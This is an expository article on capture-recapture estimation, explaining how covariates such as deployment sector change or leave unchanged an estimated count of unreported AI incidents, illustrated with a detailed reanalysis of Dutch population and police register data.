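# Covariates in capture-recapture: breaking down an estimated count of AI incidents by deployment context

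## Estimating unreported AI incidents from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. The less two separately compiled lists overlap, the more members are probably missing from both. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith, 2023) traces the method from counts of wild animals to the 1950 United States census, where statisticians used it to estimate coverage error. When it uses several lists, the method is also called multiple systems estimation.

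Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate cases of diseases that doctors have no duty to report. *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States* applies it to ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Three data sources contained 15,927 cases for 2014, and their overlap implied another 12,578 that all three missed, or 44 percent of the estimated total. The method can also be used to count events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates, by period or region, how many deadly incidents at sea were missed by every reporting system.

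AI incidents seem well suited to capture-recapture, because several public databases collect them, some governments now require companies to report them, and nobody thinks any of these lists is complete. But most people who want an estimate of the total also want to know whether the unreported incidents happened in hospitals or in banks, with which version of a model, and to what sort of user. It is not obvious that an analyst can break down the estimate this way without distorting the total.

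### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a definition of an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the definition as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" is called a hazard.

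The AI Incident Database is a public archive that volunteers help to fill. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include near harm as well as harm, and an allegation is enough. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, and nobody is harmed, the database counts this as an incident, but the OECD classes it as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and their own working definition also includes near misses.

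The robot could never appear in a list that follows the OECD's definition of an incident. An analyst who compared such a list with the AI Incident Database would mistake the robot's absence for a gap in coverage and overestimate the number of missing incidents. To avoid this, the analyst has to restrict both lists to incidents that meet the same definition before comparing them.

### What a raw count mixes together

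*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that a raw incident count combines: how likely people are to notice and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. The first factor depends on someone detecting the harm, recognising AI as the cause, recording the incident and disclosing it, and on the report then reaching a database and falling within its scope.

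Mengesha and colleagues work through the case of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise, though only six of the twelve described individual cases. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject, harmful or not, rose threefold, from about 4 million to 12 million. The estimated share of these conversations that were harmful therefore fell by more than two fifths, which the database entries alone could not have shown. These figures are rough because data from one company, OpenAI, stand in for the whole market, and Mengesha and colleagues claim only medium confidence in them.

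Capture-recapture addresses only the first of the three, the tendency to report. It can estimate how many incidents happened from the incidents on file, provided that every incident had some chance of getting onto a list.

### The two-list estimate

Call the lists A and B. Suppose that A is a database compiled from news stories and holds 120 incidents for a given year, that B is a regulator's file of complaints and holds 80, and that 40 incidents appear in both. (The numbers are invented.)

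Treat B as a sample of all the incidents that took place. A holds 40 of B's 80, which is half. If B's incidents are no more and no less likely than others to be in A, then A holds about half of all incidents, and the total is about twice A's count, or 240. In general:

N = (A count × B count) / (count in both)

The formula follows from multiplying probabilities. A given incident has probability p of appearing in A, called A's capture probability, and probability q of appearing in B. Out of N incidents, we expect Np in A, Nq in B and, if the lists are independent, Npq in both. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives N.

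The same estimate has a second form, which is more convenient once covariates come in. Sort the incidents by whether A holds them and whether B holds them. Three of the four cells have counts: 40 in both, 80 in A only, 40 in B only. The fourth, the incidents in neither list, is the missing cell, and its estimate is:

missing cell = (A only × B only) / (count in both)

Here that gives 80 × 40 / 40 = 80. Adding the 160 incidents on file gives a total of 240 again. The two forms always agree. If m is the count in both lists, a the count in A only and b the count in B only, then (m + a)(m + b) / m = m + a + b + ab/m, which is the sum of the three observed cells and the missing one.

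The formula tends to overestimate when counts are small, and it gives no estimate when the lists share no incidents. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which measured how completely two reporting systems recorded cases of that disease, therefore uses Chapman's correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and then subtracts one from the result. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 240 to 238. The correction matters more when an analyst splits the lists into sectors with small counts.

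### What the estimate assumes

Hammond and colleagues list five assumptions. First, the population is closed, so both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents. Second, linkage, which matches records in the two lists that describe the same incident, has no errors. Third, neither list contains entries that do not belong. Fourth, the lists are independent, so an incident's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. Fifth, in at least one list, every incident has the same capture probability.

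Linkage errors can change the estimate substantially. If the analyst above had failed to recognise 10 of the 40 shared incidents, the overlap would have fallen to 30 and the estimate would have risen from 240 to 320. The lists may also include entries that do not belong, because the AI Incident Database records allegations without adjudicating them.

The last assumption requires capture probabilities to be equal across incidents in only one of the two lists. Van der Heijden, Whittaker and colleagues (2012), in *People Born in the Middle East but Residing in the Netherlands*, note the common but mistaken belief that they must be equal in both. Suppose the news database (A) catches half of the incidents of every kind, while the complaints file (B) contains a disproportionate share of hospital incidents. A will still contain half of the hospital incidents in B and half of the others, so the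 share of B found in A equals A's true coverage. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) gives a still weaker condition, under which capture probabilities may vary in both lists as long as the two sets of probabilities are uncorrelated.

An AI incident's chances of appearing on different lists are probably correlated. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A spectacular failure at a famous company is more likely than a quiet one to make the news, and probably also more likely to prompt a complaint. If so, the lists overlap more than they would if they were independent, and the estimate is too low.

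The estimate falls further below the true count when the lists cover less of the population. In simulations with a true population of 1,000, Hammond and colleagues gave the lists capture probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an odds ratio of 2, meaning the odds of being in B were twice as high for members of A as for everyone else. The average estimate was 958, about 4 percent too low. With capture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the shortfall was under 2 percent. Those lists are about as complete as a census, however. If each list held only a tenth of the population, the same odds ratio would make the estimate about 41 percent too low, and a database of AI incidents may hold even less than a tenth.

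An analyst cannot detect this error from the two lists alone. They supply three counts, and the estimate uses all three, leaving none to check independence. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) states more generally that, without a further assumption, the observed pattern of list membership gives no information about the share of the population that the lists captured. To estimate the number of incidents on neither list, the analyst must therefore add an identifying assumption that the counts cannot test. With a third list, the analyst can allow for dependence between pairs of lists, but only by assuming that no three-way dependence remains.

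### Covariates, strata and notation

A covariate is a recorded characteristic of an incident, such as its sector, the model version or the type of user. Incidents that share a value of a covariate form a stratum. Van der Heijden and colleagues give two reasons for including covariates. Covariates allow capture probabilities to differ between strata, so the lists need only be independent within each stratum. They also let the analyst describe the cases missing from every list.

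Suppose the 160 incidents on file in the example are all labeled with a sector, and the analyst applies the formula separately to health care and to all other sectors combined.

| | In A | In B | In both | Missing cell | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 40 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 100 |
| Other sectors | 80 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Sum of the two strata | 120 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
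| All incidents, undivided | 120 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 240 |

Dividing the same incidents by context lowers the estimated total by 40. By these estimates, the news database holds 40 percent of health incidents and 80 percent of the others, while the complaints file holds 60 percent of health incidents and 20 percent of the others. Because each list has better coverage of the group that the other covers less well, the two overlap less than independent lists would. This small overlap inflates the undivided formula's estimate of missing incidents.

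Statisticians usually carry out such calculations with a log-linear model. For two lists without a covariate, the model writes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms:

log(expected count) = constant + A term + B term + AB term

The AB term is the logarithm of the odds ratio between the lists. Four terms are one too many for three observed counts, so the analyst sets the AB term to zero, which is the assumption of independence in another guise. A shorthand with square brackets then records which variables a model allows to be associated. Each bracket names a set of totals that the fitted model has to reproduce, and variables in the same bracket may depend on each other directly. With X for the covariate, three models come up again and again:

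- [A][B] reads "A and B are independent". There is no covariate.
- [AX][B] reads "X goes with A but not with B, and the lists are independent". Sectors may differ in how well A covers them, while B covers all of them equally well.
- [AX][BX] reads "X goes with A and X goes with B, and within each value of X the lists are independent". Both lists may cover some sectors better than others.

In the example, [A][B] gives a total of 240, and [AX][BX] gives 200, the sum of the estimates for the two strata. [AX][B] also gives 240, because a single covariate changes the total only when the model links it to both lists.

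Fitting the model with and without the covariate shows whether the covariate changes the estimated total, but not whether either total is right. The move from 240 to 200 would be an improvement if sector were the only thing that made the lists dependent. If dramatic incidents within health care also tend to reach both lists, then 200 is too low, and 240 may have been closer to the truth by accident. An unchanged total would be no more reassuring, since both models could give the same wrong estimate.

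### What a count by sector is good for

A regulator who saw only the files would find 76 health incidents and 84 others. If the breakdown is sound, an estimated 24 more health incidents and 16 more others reached neither list, and the news database misses more than half of all health incidents. *Hepatitis A surveillance* similarly broke its estimates down by age, sex, size of municipality and reporting centre, among other things, which lets a health authority see where its reporting is weak.

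Such a result for AI would suggest whom to ask about the missing incidents. Wei and Heim point out that different parties often know of different incidents. They cite a study of an emergency room in which health care providers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. If the missing AI incidents are mostly in hospitals, a reporting channel for nurses and patients would probably be more useful than another newspaper search.

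Capture-recapture improves only the count of incidents. To calculate a rate, the regulator also needs a measure of the opportunities for harm, such as how much AI is used in each context. The equal counts in the example, 100 incidents in health care and 100 elsewhere, don't show that AI is equally safe in both. If health care accounted for a tenth of all use, its incidents would be nine times as frequent per use as those elsewhere.

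Epidemiologists often have the denominator they need to turn an estimated count into a rate. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* estimated 3.84 cases a year per 100,000 children under 15 in an Italian region, compared with 0.54 from telephone surveillance alone. For AI incidents, the denominator is seldom available. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) names self-driving cars as the exception, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For health care, he finds three possible denominators: model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informed, and patient encounters in which a system was active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms, and most electronic health records do not yet log which decisions a model informed.

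## Dutch population and police registers: when adding a covariate leaves the total unchanged

The rule for when a covariate changes an estimated total comes from work on the Dutch census of 2011. The Netherlands compiles its census from administrative registers, and census regulations require it to report how well those registers cover the population. Van der Heijden and colleagues tried out a method for measuring this coverage on people aged 15 to 64 with Afghan, Iranian or Iraqi nationality in 2007.

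List A is the GBA, the municipal population register of people who live in the country legally and have registered. List B is the HKS, a police register of people suspected of an offence. If a suspect is not in the GBA, the police take fingerprints to recognise the person later. The HKS therefore contains some people whom the GBA lacks, which makes it useful here.

### 6,170 missing people

Linkage found 1,085 people in both registers, 26,254 in the GBA only and 255 in the HKS only. The two-list formula gives the missing cell:

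26,254 × 255 / 1,085 = 6,170.3

The estimated population is about 33,764, including the 27,594 people on record. The GBA holds 1,085 of the 1,340 suspects in the HKS, or 81 percent.

All this assumes that the registers are independent, and van der Heijden and colleagues see plausible reasons why dependence could bias the estimate in either direction. People without papers may avoid the police, in which case fewer of them appear in the HKS and 6,170 is too low. Or they may be more involved in activities that lead to an arrest, in which case it is too high. The only relevant research van der Heijden and colleagues found followed people released from the Los Angeles County Jail, and rearrest rates did not differ between those who could be deported and those who could not. They doubt that this tells us much about the Netherlands.

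They therefore start from independence and try to weaken the assumption with covariates.

### Adding gender

Both registers record gender, so the three counts can be split.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both registers | 972 | 113 | 1,085 |
| GBA only | 14,883 | 11,371 | 26,254 |
| HKS only | 234 | 21 | 255 |

The police register includes 6.1 percent of the men in the population register (GBA) and 1.0 percent of the women. The population register's coverage varies much less by gender, with 81 percent of the male suspects and 84 percent of the female suspects included.

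Van der Heijden and colleagues fitted the model without a covariate and the three models from section 1, with X standing for gender. The deviance in the table measures how far a model's fitted counts are from the observed counts, and it is zero for a perfect fit. The degrees of freedom are the number of restrictions that the counts can test. With one degree of freedom, a deviance above 3.84 indicates a misfit at the usual 5 percent level.

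| Model | Gender is linked to | Deviance | Degrees of freedom | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [A][B] | (not in the model) | 0.0 | 0 | 6,170.3 |
| [AX][B] | GBA | 548.5 | 1 | 6,170.3 |
| [A][BX] | HKS | 1.1 | 1 | 6,170.3 |
| [AX][BX] | both | 0.0 | 0 | 5,696.1 |

[AX][B] fits very poorly because it assumes that men and women are equally likely to be in the police register, while [A][BX] fits well. Both give exactly the same total as ignoring gender, but they divide the people missing from both registers very differently between men and women. Only the model that links gender to both registers changes the total, lowering it by 474 people.

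### Why a link to one list leaves the total alone

We start with [AX][B]. As before, m is the count in both lists, a the count in A only and b the count in B only. A subscript x marks the count for one gender.

The only people on record outside the GBA are those who appear in the HKS alone. Because the model includes the bracket [AX], its fitted counts of these people by sex equal the observed counts b_x, which are 234 men and 21 women.

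The model links the HKS neither to gender nor to the GBA. So for each person inside the HKS there must be the same number of people outside it, whichever group one looks at. The members of the GBA supply that number: a / m = 26,254 / 1,085, or about 24.2. Applying it to the people outside the GBA gives the missing cell for each gender:

missing cell for x = b_x × a / m

For men this is 234 × 24.2, or 5,662.2 before rounding, and for women 21 × 24.2, or 508.1. The factor a / m is the same in both, so adding up over gender only adds up the b_x, and their sum is b:

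sum of the missing cells = (sum of b_x) × a / m = ab / m

That is the formula without gender. The argument works for any number of strata.

For [A][BX] the lists swap roles. The missing cell for each gender becomes a_x × b / m, and the sum is again ab / m. This is why, as section 1 noted, only one of the two lists needs equal capture probabilities.

### When both lists are linked to the covariate

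Under [AX][BX], each gender has its own ratio for each list, and the missing cell for gender x is a_x × b_x / m_x. This gives 3,582.9 for men and 2,113.2 for women. The two terms have no common factor that can be taken outside the sum.

How far the total moves can be worked out exactly. For each stratum, define two ratios:

- r_x = a_x / m_x, the number of people in A only for each person in both
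- s_x = b_x / m_x, the number of people in B only for each person in both

The missing cell of a stratum is then m_x × r_x × s_x. Summed over the strata, this is m times the average of the product r × s, if each stratum counts in proportion to its m_x. The formula without a covariate is m times the average of r times the average of s. An average of products differs from a product of averages by the covariance, so:

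missing with covariate − missing without = m × covariance of r and s

In the Dutch data, r is 15.3 for men and 100.6 for women, while s is 0.241 for men and 0.186 for women. The covariance is −0.437, and multiplying it by 1,085 gives −474.

The same calculation explains the invented example in section 1, where splitting by sector lowered the estimate from 240 to 200. In that example, r was 0.67 for health care and 4 for other sectors, s was 1.5 and 0.25 respectively, and the covariance was −1. Multiplying the covariance by the 40 incidents in both lists gives the change of −40.

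If either ratio is the same in every stratum, as in the models [AX][B] and [A][BX], the covariance is zero. If both ratios differ between strata, the size of the shift depends on the product of the two differences, so a tiny difference in one list's coverage can matter a good deal when the difference in the other's is very large.

### A link too weak to detect

This happens with gender. The model [A][BX] leaves out the link between gender and the GBA, and its deviance is 1.1 on one degree of freedom. If there were no such link, chance alone would produce a deviance at least that large about 29 percent of the time, so the test gives no reason to add the link. An analyst who prefers the simplest model that fits would choose [A][BX], treat gender as irrelevant to the total and report 6,170 missing people. Adding the link gives 5,696.

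The two models' fitted counts differ by only a few people. Of the 134 women in the police register (HKS), 21 are absent from the GBA, compared with 25.5 under [A][BX]. But 11,371 women are in the GBA only and 113 are in both registers, so each of those 21 women adds about 101 to the estimated number of women in neither register. Each man in the HKS only adds about 15 men. A difference of four or five women in such a small cell could easily be due to chance, yet it shifts the estimate by hundreds.

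The test is weak because only people in the HKS provide information about how well the GBA covers each gender. Everyone outside the HKS is on record only because they are in the GBA. If every count were four times as large, the deviance would be about 4.6 and the link would be significant under the usual test, but the missed count would still fall by 7.7 percent.

Gerritse, van der Heijden and Bakker (2015) reanalysed the same registers in *Sensitivity of Population Size Estimation for Violating Parametric Assumptions in Log-linear Models*. They put the standard error of the missed count at 441 without gender and at 576 under [AX][BX]. The gap of 474 is about one standard error, which is too small to establish that adding gender has improved the estimate but large enough to matter to someone who has to publish a number.

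Gerritse and colleagues also argue that the effect of a link between a list and a covariate needs no sensitivity analysis, because researchers can use the counts to test for the link but not for dependence between the lists. They are right about what can be tested, but a test that finds no link does not show that including one in the model would leave the total unchanged. If the total is what matters, it seems safer to keep the link in the model and accept the larger standard error, or at least to publish the totals with and without it.

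Tests on AI incident data will probably be weaker than this one. To find out whether a news database covers health care worse than other sectors, an analyst would calculate what share of each sector's incidents in the complaints file also appear in the news database. The Dutch test used 1,340 suspects. With only 80 incidents in the complaints file, an analyst could detect only large differences.

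### The general condition

Writing out the sums becomes tedious with several covariates, so a rule that uses only the brackets is helpful. Van der Heijden and colleagues base theirs on *Collapsibility and Response Variables in Contingency Tables* (Asmussen and Edwards, 1982), a preprint of an article published in *Biometrika* the following year.

Asmussen and Edwards consider two ways of removing a variable. The first is to fit the model to the full table and then sum the fitted counts over that variable. The second is to delete the variable from the model's brackets and then fit the reduced model to the smaller table. If both always give the same estimates, the model is collapsible onto the remaining variables.

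They also found a way to check whether a model is collapsible without fitting it. In a graph of the model, each variable is a point, and a line joins any two variables that share a bracket. The variables to be dropped form one or more connected groups. The model is collapsible if and only if, for each group, the remaining variables joined to it all fit inside a single bracket. This is because dropping a variable creates an association between the variables it used to connect, and the smaller model has a term for that association only if the original model already lets those variables be associated freely.

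*Revisiting Madigan and Mosurski* (Heng, He and colleagues, 2025) traces collapsibility to papers by Yule in 1903 and Simpson in 1951, and credits Asmussen and Edwards with the first rigorous account for log-linear models. Asmussen and Edwards say their definition apparently first appeared in lecture notes by Steffen Lauritzen in 1979.

### The cell that nobody can observe

The theorem assumes that every combination of categories can occur in the table. In capture-recapture, one combination never occurs, because people missing from both lists are not recorded.

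Entering a zero for that combination would make the theorem give a wrong rule for population totals. A log-linear model can produce a zero in that combination alone only through a term that joins A, B and X, so the model would have to be [ABX]. Gender is linked to A and B, which share that bracket, so the theorem would always permit dropping gender. But dropping gender from [AX][BX] changes the missed count from 5,696 to 6,170.

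Van der Heijden and colleagues instead define the model on the three observed combinations: both lists, A only and B only. In this smaller table, a missing line between A and B no longer means that the lists are independent. Among the 27,594 people on record, 99.1 percent are in the GBA and 4.9 percent are in the HKS, so independence would put 4.8 percent in both. The actual share is 3.9 percent, because anyone absent from one register must be in the other. They assume independence only afterwards, to extend the fitted model to the missing cell.

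They then state that for the total to stay unchanged, the model has to be collapsible onto two margins, the table of list A by the covariates and the table of list B by the covariates. These two tables are sufficient because together they determine all the observed cells. Within a stratum, the people on record who are not in A are in B only, and those who are not in B are in A only. Subtracting the A-only count from the total for A gives the number in both.

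Van der Heijden and colleagues call this condition equivalent to an unchanged total, which is a little too brief. Their proofs require both that the margins stay the same when the covariate is dropped and that the lists are independent within the remaining strata. Both [A][B] and [AX][BX] reproduce the 27,339 people in the GBA and the 1,340 in the HKS, so merging the genders changes neither margin, but the estimate still changes. This is because lists that are independent among men and among women need not be independent in the combined population. If [AX][BX] is right, the odds ratio between the registers in the merged table is 0.92, whereas the formula without gender assumes that it is 1.

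### The short-path test

Van der Heijden and colleagues also give a test that uses a drawing of the model, so an analyst doesn't have to check these conditions one at a time. The analyst draws the points and lines as before and looks for short paths from A to B. A path is short if none of its points can be skipped by following another line in the drawing. Dropping a covariate changes the estimated total if the covariate lies on a short path and leaves the total unchanged otherwise.

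The name "short path" is slightly misleading. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multiple system estimation using covariates having missing values and measurement error* that a short path can run through many points. It only needs to have no shortcut.

When gender (X) is the only covariate, paths between registers A and B are easy to check. In [AX][B], gender is connected only to A, so no path leads to B, whereas [AX][BX] contains the path A–X–B.

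Van der Heijden and colleagues then add age, divided into four groups. Below, X1 is gender and X2 is age, and the labels M4 to M12 are theirs.

| Model | Short paths from A to B | Deviance (degrees of freedom) | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4: [AX1][BX2] | none | 617.6 (13) | 6,170.3 |
| M7: [AX1][BX2][X1X2] | A–X1–X2–B | 588.6 (10) | 6,179.4 |
| M8: [AX1][BX1][BX2] | A–X1–B | 69.1 (12) | 5,696.1 |
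| M11: [AX1][BX1X2] | A–X1–B | 4.9 (6) | 5,696.1 |
| M12: [AX1X2][BX1X2] | A–X1–B and A–X2–B | 0.0 (0) | 5,910.1 |

In M4, gender affects the coverage of the GBA and age affects the coverage of the HKS, but gender and age are unrelated. No path connects the two lists, so the estimate is the same as without covariates. The capture probabilities of both lists can therefore vary, as long as they vary with characteristics that are unrelated to each other.

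M7 adds a line between gender and age, which completes a path between the two registers. The path passes through four points, but it counts as short because it has no shortcut. Both covariates are therefore needed, since removing either one breaks the path and returns the estimate to 6,170.3.

In M8, age is linked only to the police register, and the only path between the two registers runs through gender. Adding age therefore leaves the estimated total the same as with gender alone.

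In M11, age is linked to both gender and the HKS, so there is a second path, A–X1–X2–B. Gender is also linked directly to the HKS, so the path can be shortened by leaving out age. By the test, dropping age should therefore leave the total unchanged, and it does. The proof above confirms this. Among men, M11 links age to the HKS but not to the GBA, which is the model [A][BX] with age as the covariate. The missing-cell estimates for the age groups therefore sum to the estimate for men as a whole. The same holds for women, and the estimates for men and women add up to 5,696.1.

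M12 also links age to the GBA. One path now runs through age alone and another through gender alone, so both covariates affect the total.

A result from Heng and colleagues also explains why the test works. They show that for a broad class of models, a model is collapsible onto a set of variables exactly when, for every two variables in the set that share no line, the set also contains a minimal group of variables that separates them. In M7, only age separates gender from the police register, so dropping age leaves no variable that can account for their association. In M11, gender and the police register share a line, so they need no separator.

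### What the deviances add

The table contains a second link that cannot be detected from the counts, between the GBA and age. M11 fits well without it, with a deviance of 4.9 on six degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger deviance more than half the time. An analyst would normally stop there and report 5,696. M12 also lets the GBA's coverage vary with age, which raises the missed count by 214. This offsets almost half of the 474 drop from adding the undetected link between the GBA and gender.

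The link between gender and age shows the opposite pattern. Adding it to M4 lowers the deviance by 29.0 for three degrees of freedom, which is far beyond chance, yet the missed count rises by only 9. The path in M7 has three links in a row, and the one between gender and the GBA is weak, which is probably why so little of the association passes along it. A significance test measures how sure we can be that a link exists, but the link's effect on the total depends on its position in the model and what it connects to.

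Models that fit the data very differently can give the same total. M8 and M11 both estimate 5,696.1, with deviances of 69.1 and 4.9. A model with gender linked to both registers and age linked to nothing gives the same estimate, with a deviance of 228.6. The choice among these models therefore matters for a breakdown by age but not for the total. *Dual- and multiple-system estimation with fully and partially observed covariates* (Van der Heijden, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers how such sets of equal totals can help in choosing a model.

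### Active and passive covariates

Van der Heijden and colleagues call a covariate active if dropping it changes the estimated total, and passive if dropping it does not. Whether a covariate is active or passive depends on the model. For the same people and registers, gender is passive in [A][BX] and active in [AX][BX].

Region can be a passive covariate. Suppose that one list covers a whole country and another covers only the north. If the first list covers all regions equally well, region is linked only to the second list in the drawing, and the analyst can ignore the gap in that list when estimating the national total. If the first list also covers the south less well, region becomes an active covariate.

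A passive covariate allows a breakdown of the total without changing it, and van der Heijden and colleagues use one in this way to describe the people who are missing from the GBA. Keeping a covariate passive can also make an estimate usable by reducing the number of strata. Their largest model of this type makes gender, age and nationality all active, which spreads the 1,085 people in both registers over 24 strata. It estimates that 5,504.6 people are in neither register, for a total of 33,098.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 32,209 to infinity. The interval comes from simulating new data from the fitted model and estimating again each time, and the formula divides by zero if a simulated stratum has nobody in both registers.

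To avoid this, van der Heijden and colleagues made nationality passive by removing its link to the GBA and keeping its link to the HKS. The total became 33,504.1, with an interval from about 32,480 to 35,470. This is necessarily the same total as M12's, because gender and age are the only active covariates left.

The simpler model shifted the estimate again, by about 405 people. Its fit is acceptable, but only just, at the usual 5 percent level, with a deviance of 24.9 on 16 degrees of freedom. The analysts made nationality passive because they needed a stable estimate, so the result does not show that nationality makes no difference to who gets into the population register.

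An analyst of AI incidents will meet the same problem sooner, because a split by sector, model version and user type can easily produce more strata than there are incidents that appear in both lists. Some covariates will then have to be passive, and it would be better to choose them from knowledge of how each list collects incidents than from a test with almost no power.

### Gender and the independence assumption

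All the totals so far lie within about 2 percent of each other, from 33,099 to 33,773. The models all assume independence within strata, so the totals may all be wrong even though they agree.

Gerritse and colleagues calculated what would happen if the registers were dependent. If the odds ratio between them is θ, the missed count is θ times the estimate under independence. As θ goes from 0.5 to 2, the missed count ranges from 3,085 to 12,341 without gender in the model and from 2,848 to 11,392 with it, which is hardly narrower. Adding gender changes the total as much as setting θ to 0.92 in the table without gender, a small change compared with the range of 0.5 to 2.

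They repeated the analysis for people with Polish nationality in 2009. Many Poles came to the Netherlands for temporary work and never registered, and the GBA held only 21 percent of the Polish suspects in the police register. It held 19 percent of the men and 39 percent of the women, a clearly statistically significant difference. Linking gender to both registers in the model cut the estimated number of missing Poles by a quarter, from 152,567 to 114,548. Even with gender in the model, the estimate ranges from 57,274 to 229,095 as θ goes from 0.5 to 2.

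## The same Dutch registers: describing the people whom neither list holds

Models that give the same estimate of how many people are missing from both Dutch registers can still differ in their estimates of who those people are. In two of the models that van der Heijden and colleagues fitted, gender is a passive covariate, so both models give the same total as the formula without gender. Both estimate that 6,170 people are in neither the population register (GBA) nor the police register (HKS). In one model 92 percent of these people are men, and in the other 57 percent are.

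| Model | Men in neither register | Women in neither register | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| [AX][B]: gender linked to the GBA | 5,662 | 508 | 92% |
| [A][BX]: gender linked to the HKS | 3,498 | 2,673 | 57% |
| [AX][BX]: gender linked to both | 3,583 | 2,113 | 63% |

### Where each split comes from

[AX][B] divides the 6,170 in the same ratio as the suspects outside the GBA, 234 men to 21 women, as section 2 showed. Those suspects represent everybody outside the GBA only if the HKS covers men and women equally well.

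[A][BX] assumes instead that the GBA covers men and women equally well. The people outside the GBA must then have the same gender ratio as the people inside it, 58 percent men. (The share of men among people in neither register is slightly lower, because the suspects outside the GBA are mostly men.) This breakdown therefore cannot show whether men or women are more likely to go unregistered, since the model assumes they are equally likely.

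The counts fit [A][BX] much better than [AX][B]. If the HKS covered men and women equally well, as [AX][B] assumes, about 456 women would be in both registers, but only 113 are. [AX][B] therefore has a deviance of 548.5, against 1.1 for [A][BX].

However, the deviance only measures the fit to people on record. To draw a conclusion about people missing from both registers, we have to assume that the registers are independent within each gender. If the odds ratio between them were instead 1.58 among men and 0.24 among women, we would multiply the estimates under [AX][BX] by these ratios and get 5,662 men and 508 women. This is the split that seemed to be ruled out, yet it fits the observed counts perfectly. Such opposite patterns are hard to explain, but we cannot rule them out from the counts.

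Gerritse and colleagues considered the case where the two registers depend on each other equally strongly for men and for women. Such dependence can make the estimated total badly wrong, but it leaves the share of men at 63 percent.

### Covariates that only one register records

Gender is in both registers. Marital status is only in the GBA, and the police region in which a suspect was arrested is only in the HKS. Analysts usually ignore covariates that are in only one register, because their values are missing for some people after the registers are linked. Zwane and van der Heijden (2007), in *Analysing capture-recapture data when some variables of heterogeneous catchability are not collected*, developed a way to use these covariates and applied it to data on neural tube defects in the Netherlands.

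With these two covariates, the Dutch counts look like this:

| | In HKS, large city | In HKS, elsewhere | Not in HKS, region unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In GBA, unmarried | 259 | 539 | 13,898 |
| In GBA, married | 110 | 177 | 12,356 |
| Not in GBA, marital status unknown | 91 | 164 | (not observed) |

Later articles label some of these rows and columns differently, but only these labels agree with the final estimates in the 2012 article.

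Because each register records only one of the two covariates, there are eight observed counts instead of twelve, and this limits the links that a model can contain. The largest possible model is [AR][BM][MR], where M is marital status and R is region. It seems the wrong way round, since it links each covariate to the register that does not record it.

This is because a covariate recorded in only one register can be linked only to membership of the other. Among people in the GBA, 5.4 percent of the unmarried and 2.3 percent of the married are also in the HKS, so marital status is linked to HKS membership. The counts cannot show whether it is also linked to GBA membership, because nobody outside the GBA has a recorded marital status. Similarly, among suspects in the HKS, 80 percent of those from large cities and 81 percent of the others are also in the GBA.

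### Filling the gaps with the EM algorithm

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between filling in missing data and fitting a model to the result. Van der Heijden, Smith and colleagues, in *An Overview of Population Size Estimation* (2018), describe the steps for this table:

1. Divide each incomplete count evenly. The 13,898 unmarried people with no known region become 6,949 in large cities and 6,949 elsewhere, and the 91 big-city suspects with no known marital status become 45.5 unmarried and 45.5 married.
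2. Fit the log-linear model to the twelve completed counts, leaving out the cells for people in neither register. This is the maximization step.
3. Divide each incomplete count again, this time in proportion to the fitted counts. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The algorithm can be slow. After one round, the estimated big-city share of the 13,898 has fallen only from 50 to about 49 percent, and it has to reach 32.5 percent. Only 798 of the 14,696 unmarried people in the GBA have a known region, so the fit still depends mostly on the first guesses for the others. Each round closes roughly a twentieth of the remaining gap to 32.5 percent.

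In the end, the 13,898 divide into 4,510.8 and 9,387.2, in the ratio of 259 to 539, which is the split among unmarried people who are in both registers. The 91 divide into 63.9 unmarried and 27.1 married, in the ratio of 259 to 110. An analyst could have calculated these proportions directly for a table this small. With more covariates or fewer links in the model, the fitted counts may not follow from simple ratios.

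The fit improves with every round, but the algorithm could in principle stop at a solution that is only locally best. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend trying several starting values, and say they have never come across a second solution.

The last step is the usual two-list formula, applied to each combination of marital status and region. For unmarried people in large cities it gives:

4,510.8 × 63.9 / 259 = 1,112.4

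The four combinations add up to 6,175.9 people in neither register.

### Why the total hardly moves

Without covariates the estimate was 6,170.3, so marital status and region together add fewer than six people. By the short-path test from section 2, they can change the total because the model contains the path A–R–M–B, which runs from the GBA through region and marital status to the HKS. Removing the link between region and marital status breaks this path, so both covariates become passive and the estimate returns to 6,170.3.

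A covariate recorded in just one list therefore cannot change the estimated total by itself. The total can change only if the other list records a related covariate that the first list lacks. If a complaints file recorded the type of user and a news database recorded no related covariate, adding user type would break down the estimated number of AI incidents without changing it.

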